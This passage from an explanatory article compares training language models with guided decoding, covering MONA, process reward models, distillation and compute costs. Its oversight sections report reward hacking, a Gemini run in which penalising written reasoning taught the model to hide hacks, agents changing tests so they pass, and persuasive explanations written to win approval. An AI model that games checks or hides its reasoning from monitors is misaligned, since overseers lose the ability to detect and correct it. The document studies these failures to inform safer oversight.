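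MONA need not lose much performance if the approval is good. If the approval equals each step's value under an optimal policy, MONA's policy is also optimal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval comes from the value of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so it can improve on imitation. A developer can also reward each step for outcomes a few steps later. In a simulated grid, extending this horizon tended to improve performance but made reward hacking more common.

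The task in that grid is to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent can get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Using the original team's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA and exact approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

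Real overseers are not exact, so Heath replaced the approval with two trained classifiers, one to predict the intended behaviour and one to predict hacking. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely does the task has little opportunity to hack it, so this result is only weak evidence about whether learned approval would be safe after full training.

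In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, since developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They think MONA is most useful when developers can't rely on either their outcome measure or a monitor to catch every failure.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Monitoring often relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes an OpenAI study in which monitors that read this reasoning detected misbehaviour far more accurately than monitors that were given only the model's actions. The study also found that training directly against the reasoning can quickly teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving.

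Google later saw a similar effect in a small training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the run, which was not part of any production model, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

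| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% of its starting level |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% of their starting level |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 36.4% in the last row is a share of reward hacks, not of all solutions. The 61% fall is in how often certain terms appeared rather than in the number of openly mentioned hacks. If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would fall from 89 to 80, a 10% drop. If openly mentioned hacks had really fallen by 61%, to 35, the total would have fallen by nearly half, to about 54.

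The model therefore probably wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned, or less about shortcuts it considered and rejected. Either way, someone monitoring only the terms would have concluded that hacking was falling when it was probably rising.

Such mentions stayed about as frequent in a comparable run without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Cheng notes that Gemini models have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and a model with less control might conceal less. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

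### Approving an action or scoring its explanation

MONA's approval and Google's accidental penalty both apply to single steps, but they can reward very different behaviour. For example, a coding agent whose program fails a test can repair the program or change the test, and it also writes a sentence about its plan.

| Action | Written plan | Penalty on the action | Penalty on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
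| Repairs the program | "I'll fix the bug" | No | No |
| Changes the test | "I'll change the test so that it passes" | Yes | Yes |
| Changes the test | "I'll update the files" | Yes | No |

An agent can avoid a penalty on its text by changing one sentence, but to avoid a penalty on the action it has to stop changing the test or find a way to do so undetected. Having an overseer read the explanation before approving the action is an intermediate case. Farquhar and colleagues allow this in MONA but warn that it can make single-step hacking more likely. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for example by writing a persuasive explanation.

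Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when the reward ignores that reasoning. In the toy experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models for admitting in their final output that they had cheated. The admissions also disappeared from the reasoning, although no penalty applied there. The same weights produce both texts, so training that changes one can also change the other. These experiments penalised the admission rather than the cheating, so they don't show that penalising the cheating itself would have the same effect.

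In mathematics, actions and explanations are harder to separate. The line "25 × 3 = 75" is both a step of the solution and text that an overseer reads, so training against a PRM always rewards or penalizes that text too. A developer can limit this by having the PRM score only a final written solution, not the earlier reasoning. Distillation also changes the text. If a teacher never writes "I'm guessing here", a student may stop writing it but still guess. The self-distilled models that Kim and colleagues studied lost many of their expressions of doubt, which would make weak reasoning look more certain to a reader.

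### Selection leaves the model's habits in place

Guided decoding avoids one part of this problem because it doesn't change the weights. The model cannot learn from the scorer to conceal a shortcut, and an operator can switch the scorer off and read what the model writes without it. But selection still favours text that the scorer rates highly. These conclusions about oversight come from reasoning rather than experiments.

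Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20% of its candidate steps and doesn't mention 11.2% of those shortcuts, the share at the start of Google's run. Unmentioned shortcuts then make up 2.24% of all candidates. A scorer that rejects every step that openly mentions a shortcut, and treats all other steps alike, lowers the share of shortcuts from 20% to 2.7%, but a reader of the finished solution would find no mention of the ones that remain.

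The problem is worse if the scorer also gives higher scores to unmentioned shortcuts than to honest work, perhaps because their results look cleaner. With 16 candidates per step, at least one contains an unmentioned shortcut 30% of the time, and the program selects that candidate. The finished text then contains more shortcuts than the model would have taken unguided and mentions none of them.

The program can save the candidates it rejects, so an overseer can read the open mentions that selection removed. After training on a text penalty, the model may no longer write such candidates, and a developer would need an earlier copy of the weights to see them. Guidance also loses this advantage if developers train the model on the selected solutions, as Uesato and colleagues did in one of their methods, because that training builds the scorer's preferences into the weights.

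## What training and guidance cost

The operator pays for guided decoding on every query, whereas most of the cost of training comes once, before anyone uses the model.

| Cost | Training | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | Rollouts, in every round of training | Extra candidates, on every query |
| Scoring | PRM calls or teacher passes over the rollouts | PRM calls or steps by a larger model, on every query |
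| Changing weights | Updates | None |
| Memory | A teacher or PRM until training ends | A second model for as long as the service runs |
| Waiting | Developers wait for the run to finish | Users wait longer for each answer |

Someone also has to label steps and train the PRM. If a developer would use the same PRM to train the language model or to guide its generation, this work doesn't affect the choice between them.

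### When training pays for itself

Let $C$ be the cost of training, $g$ the cost of a guided query, and $u$ the cost of a query to the trained model without guidance. Training becomes cheaper than guidance after

$$n^*=\frac{C}{g-u}$$

queries. Suppose training costs \$6,000, a guided query costs \$0.008 and an unguided one costs \$0.002. The extra cost of guidance is \$0.006 per query, so training pays for itself after a million queries. The next table applies these invented prices to four models over two years.

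| Model | Queries per day | Cost of training | Extra cost of guidance | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used | 200 | \$6,000 | \$876 | Guidance |
| Heavily used | 100,000 | \$6,000 | \$438,000 | Training |
| Moderately used | 5,000 | \$6,000 | \$21,900 | Training |
| Moderately used, retrained every three months | 5,000 | \$48,000 | \$21,900 | Guidance |

The heavily used model reaches a million queries in ten days. The moderately used one takes 200 days, so a developer who switches base models every three months never recovers the cost of training. That row assumes the same scorer works with each new model.

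The formula leaves out the cost of keeping an idle scorer in memory. If the scorer needs its own rented processor at \$2 an hour, that adds about \$35,000 over two years, even if few queries arrive. Training then becomes cheaper than guidance in all four rows. For a rarely used model, guidance is therefore cheaper only if the scorer can share hardware with other work.

Training can also change the cost of an unguided query, for instance by making solutions longer, as it did for some of Rahman and colleagues' models. If training doubled that cost to \$0.004, the break-even point would rise to 1.5 million queries.

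Above all, the formula assumes that the trained model and the guided one give equally good answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring the resources needed to reach a chosen level of quality, so a method that uses few resources but never reaches that level doesn't count as efficient.

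### Rollouts take most of the training time

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write new solutions, called rollouts, after every update. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements in which generating rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time per training step. In their own runs, it took 49% on a workload with fairly short responses and 58% on one with longer reasoning.

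Some of the time spent generating solutions gives the model nothing to learn from. In GRPO, every advantage is zero if all the solutions to a problem get the same reward. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time and generates eight solutions, all eight will be correct 43% of the time, and with an outcome reward they will then have no effect on the policy. A teacher model's token-level rewards would still differ within and between those solutions.

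Rollouts also take up most of the time in distillation. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, timed the distillation of a 4-billion-weight teacher into a 1.7-billion-weight student on mathematics. Each training step took 941 seconds: 697 for the student to generate solutions, 189 to update the weights and 56 for everything else.

Reading finished text takes much less time than generating it. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced one 4-billion-weight teacher with three models with 16 billion weights in total. This raised the time per training step by only 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds.

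Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation needed for rollouts by stopping each one at a random point. A token halfway to the length limit has about a 50% chance of being generated, so when it is, it counts double in the update. This weighting keeps the average sum of the token gradients the same as with complete rollouts, unlike the fixed 100-token cutoff that Zhou and colleagues used. The updates are noisier, but accuracy was similar, at 29.4% compared with 30.1% for complete rollouts.

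Generation was almost twice as fast even though the student generated only 34% fewer tokens. The tokens it no longer generated come late in a rollout, where each one takes longer because the model has to attend to everything before it. Shorter rollouts also use less memory, so more of them can run at once.

Another option is to reuse old rollouts. In *SPEC-RL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the current model checks in parallel its solution from the previous pass through the data, keeps the opening it would still plausibly write, and continues from there. Across nine combinations of model and algorithm, this reduced the tokens written by 66% and made rollouts 2.31 times as fast on average, with little change in accuracy.

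### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison of training compute is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which compares two methods starting from the same 8-billion-weight checkpoint. Reinforcement learning used 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and reached 67.6% on the 2024 AIME, while on-policy distillation used 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%.

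The 1,800 hours can't include training the teacher, because reinforcement learning took ten times as long on the small model alone. Leaving that training out is reasonable for a developer who already has a strong teacher, or who will use one teacher for many students, as the Qwen team did. A developer without a teacher would have to train one first.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce this saving in *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025). The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 worked solutions, which brought the model to 60% on the same AIME, and then compared two ways of reaching 70%. On-policy distillation took about 150 updates. The lab estimated, by extrapolating from shorter runs, that imitation would need about two million worked solutions in total.

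The saving depends on which operations are counted. The table gives arithmetic operations in units of 10²⁰. The published ratios leave out the operations used for the first 400,000 solutions, so the last row adds them to both sides of the comparison.

| What the count includes | Imitation | On-policy distillation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions already exist | 15 | 1.66 | 9 |
| As above, ignoring the teacher's scoring | 15 | 0.82 | 18 |
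| The teacher has to write the solutions | 49 | 1.66 | 30 |
| As above, plus the first 400,000 solutions | 61 | 14 | 4.4 |

Thinking Machines Lab's ratio of 18 is an estimate in GPU hours, which takes into account that the teacher's scoring is easy to run in parallel. The operation counts assume a 32-billion-weight teacher, but the team used an 8-billion-weight one because it worked slightly better.

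These ratios compare distillation with reinforcement learning only indirectly, through the team's judgement that Qwen's reinforcement learning run used about as much computation as imitating two million solutions. For a direct test, the team trained a model by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into the model it had started from. Distillation caught up in under 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Because distillation also used shorter rollouts and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation. That figure excludes the computation reinforcement learning used to find the policy the student copied.

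Distillation doesn't always match reinforcement learning in quality either, as Liu and colleagues' TGPO experiments with a mismatched teacher showed.

### Storing the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary on-policy distillation keeps the teacher running throughout training because the student keeps writing new solutions for it to score. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, April 2026) removed this requirement. Before distillation starts, the student writes one solution to each problem, the teacher scores all of them once, and the program stores the teacher's probabilities. Training then reuses the stored solutions and probabilities, so it needs only the student in memory.

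| GPU hours | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 72 | 120 |
| Lightning OPD, total | 20 | 30 |
| – writing solutions | 10 | 10 |
| – teacher's scoring | 2 | 4 |
| – training | 8 | 16 |

The method did not reduce accuracy. The larger student averaged 57.0% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 55.6% for ordinary distillation, and the smaller one averaged 55.4%, compared with 54.4%. The method also allowed a 30-billion-weight student to be trained on a single eight-GPU machine, which didn't have enough memory to hold both the student and its teacher.

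The stored solutions come from the initial student, so the method is only approximately on-policy. Its updates exactly match those of ordinary distillation at first but can diverge as the student changes. The student also gets no feedback on kinds of mistakes it starts making during training.

The method works reliably only if the teacher that scores the solutions also wrote the examples the student first trained on. Wu and colleagues tested this by training the 8-billion-weight student on solutions by Qwen3-32B, then distilling from either Qwen3-32B or QwQ-32B. Using QwQ-32B as the teacher instead of Qwen3-32B lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 6.8 points with stored probabilities and by 3.7 points with ordinary distillation. They explain that ordinary distillation can partly recover because it keeps collecting new solutions. They also point out that Thinking Machines Lab's setup didn't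 meet this condition, since its worked solutions came from QwQ-32B and its teacher was a Qwen3 model.

This condition can add to the cost. The 30 GPU hours don't include the initial training on worked solutions, and a developer with a public set of solutions from another model may have to generate a new set with the chosen teacher.

### Spending more on harder problems

Guidance takes less computation if the program uses it only where it helps. In the standard early study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty for a particular model and chose the best search method for each level. At some budgets, this was about as accurate as best-of-N with four times as much computation.

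"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" measures difficulty by sampling 2,048 solutions to every problem, but leaves these samples out of the compute it reports. Reducing a budget from 256 samples to 64 saves 192 samples per problem, less than a tenth of the number used to measure difficulty. The paper suggests that a real system could reuse the samples in its search or train a model to predict difficulty.

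Snell and colleagues also worked out a break-even calculation for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. A model $M$ times as large costs $M$ times as much to pretrain and to run. For the same total number of operations, the original model can multiply its computation per query by

$$M+\frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

where $R$ is the number of tokens the model will write in use, divided by the number it saw in pretraining. With $M=14$, the original model can use 258 times its usual computation per query if $R=0.16$, but only 16 times if $R=22$. In their experiments, extra computation per query generally worked better on easy questions or under light use, and the larger model worked better on hard questions or under heavy use.

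Later work looks for better ways to judge difficulty. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B solves 76.2% of the problems in a 500-problem MATH test set more than 80% of the time. Dividing all 500 problems into five equal groups by success rate would label some easy ones as fairly hard, so the paper groups them by fixed success-rate thresholds instead. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) uses scores for individual steps to allocate computation while the model solves a problem, which avoids measuring difficulty separately beforehand.

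The model can also be trained to make this choice. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) used GRPO to teach a 1.5-billion-weight model to begin each response by choosing little, short or long reasoning. Its accuracy stayed close to the base model's. Responses in the two shorter modes were more accurate than those in the long one, which suggests that the model reserved long reasoning for harder problems.

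### Operation counts and waiting time

Two methods can use the same number of operations but take very different amounts of time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) calls the total number of operations "work" and the longest chain of operations that must run in order "depth". A model needs 1,000 successive passes to write 1,000 tokens, but it can read 1,000 finished tokens in one pass. The work is similar, but the depth is about 1,000 times greater for writing.

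Generation has to pause each time a step is scored. Suppose a solution has ten steps of about 100 tokens each, the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, and a scoring call takes 100 milliseconds. Best-of-8 generates eight solutions in parallel and scores them all at the end, which takes about 23 seconds if the longest has 1,160 tokens. Beam search with eight candidates per step generates about as many tokens, but at every step it has to wait for the longest candidate and then for the scores. If the longest candidate at each step has 150 tokens, the search takes 31 seconds.

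Many PRMs also reprocess the whole prefix at every call. In this example, they process 5,500 tokens per solution instead of 1,000. *KV-PRM* (2026) avoids most of this repeated work by giving the scorer the intermediate results that the generating model has already stored. This made scoring 15 to 37 times as fast per sequence.

Generating extra candidates can add less delay than the number of extra operations suggests. A GPU generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and it can use one fetch for several candidates. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that extending one line of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than sampling in parallel, but took 1.6 times as long to reach similar accuracy. The speed advantage of parallel sampling shrinks on a busy server, because other users' queries already fill the spare capacity.

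Wide searches can also run short of memory because each separate branch needs its own stored results, as *ETS* (2025) explains. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), making branches share more of these results reduced storage by a factor of up to 1.8 and made search 1.4 times as fast, with no loss of accuracy. *Kinetics* (2025) criticises Snell and colleagues' study and similar work for largely ignoring the time spent on memory access.

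The published savings from switching between models are also measured differently. RSD's 4.4-fold saving is in operations, while Arbitrage's speed-ups are in time, so we can't use these numbers to rank the methods.

Training can avoid most of the interruptions because it can score finished rollouts. In verl, a widely used training program, the teacher runs on its own GPUs and scores each solution as soon as the student finishes it, while other solutions are still in progress (Helwig, *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, 2026). SOPD's teacher also runs in parallel, but it has more work to do because it generates text.
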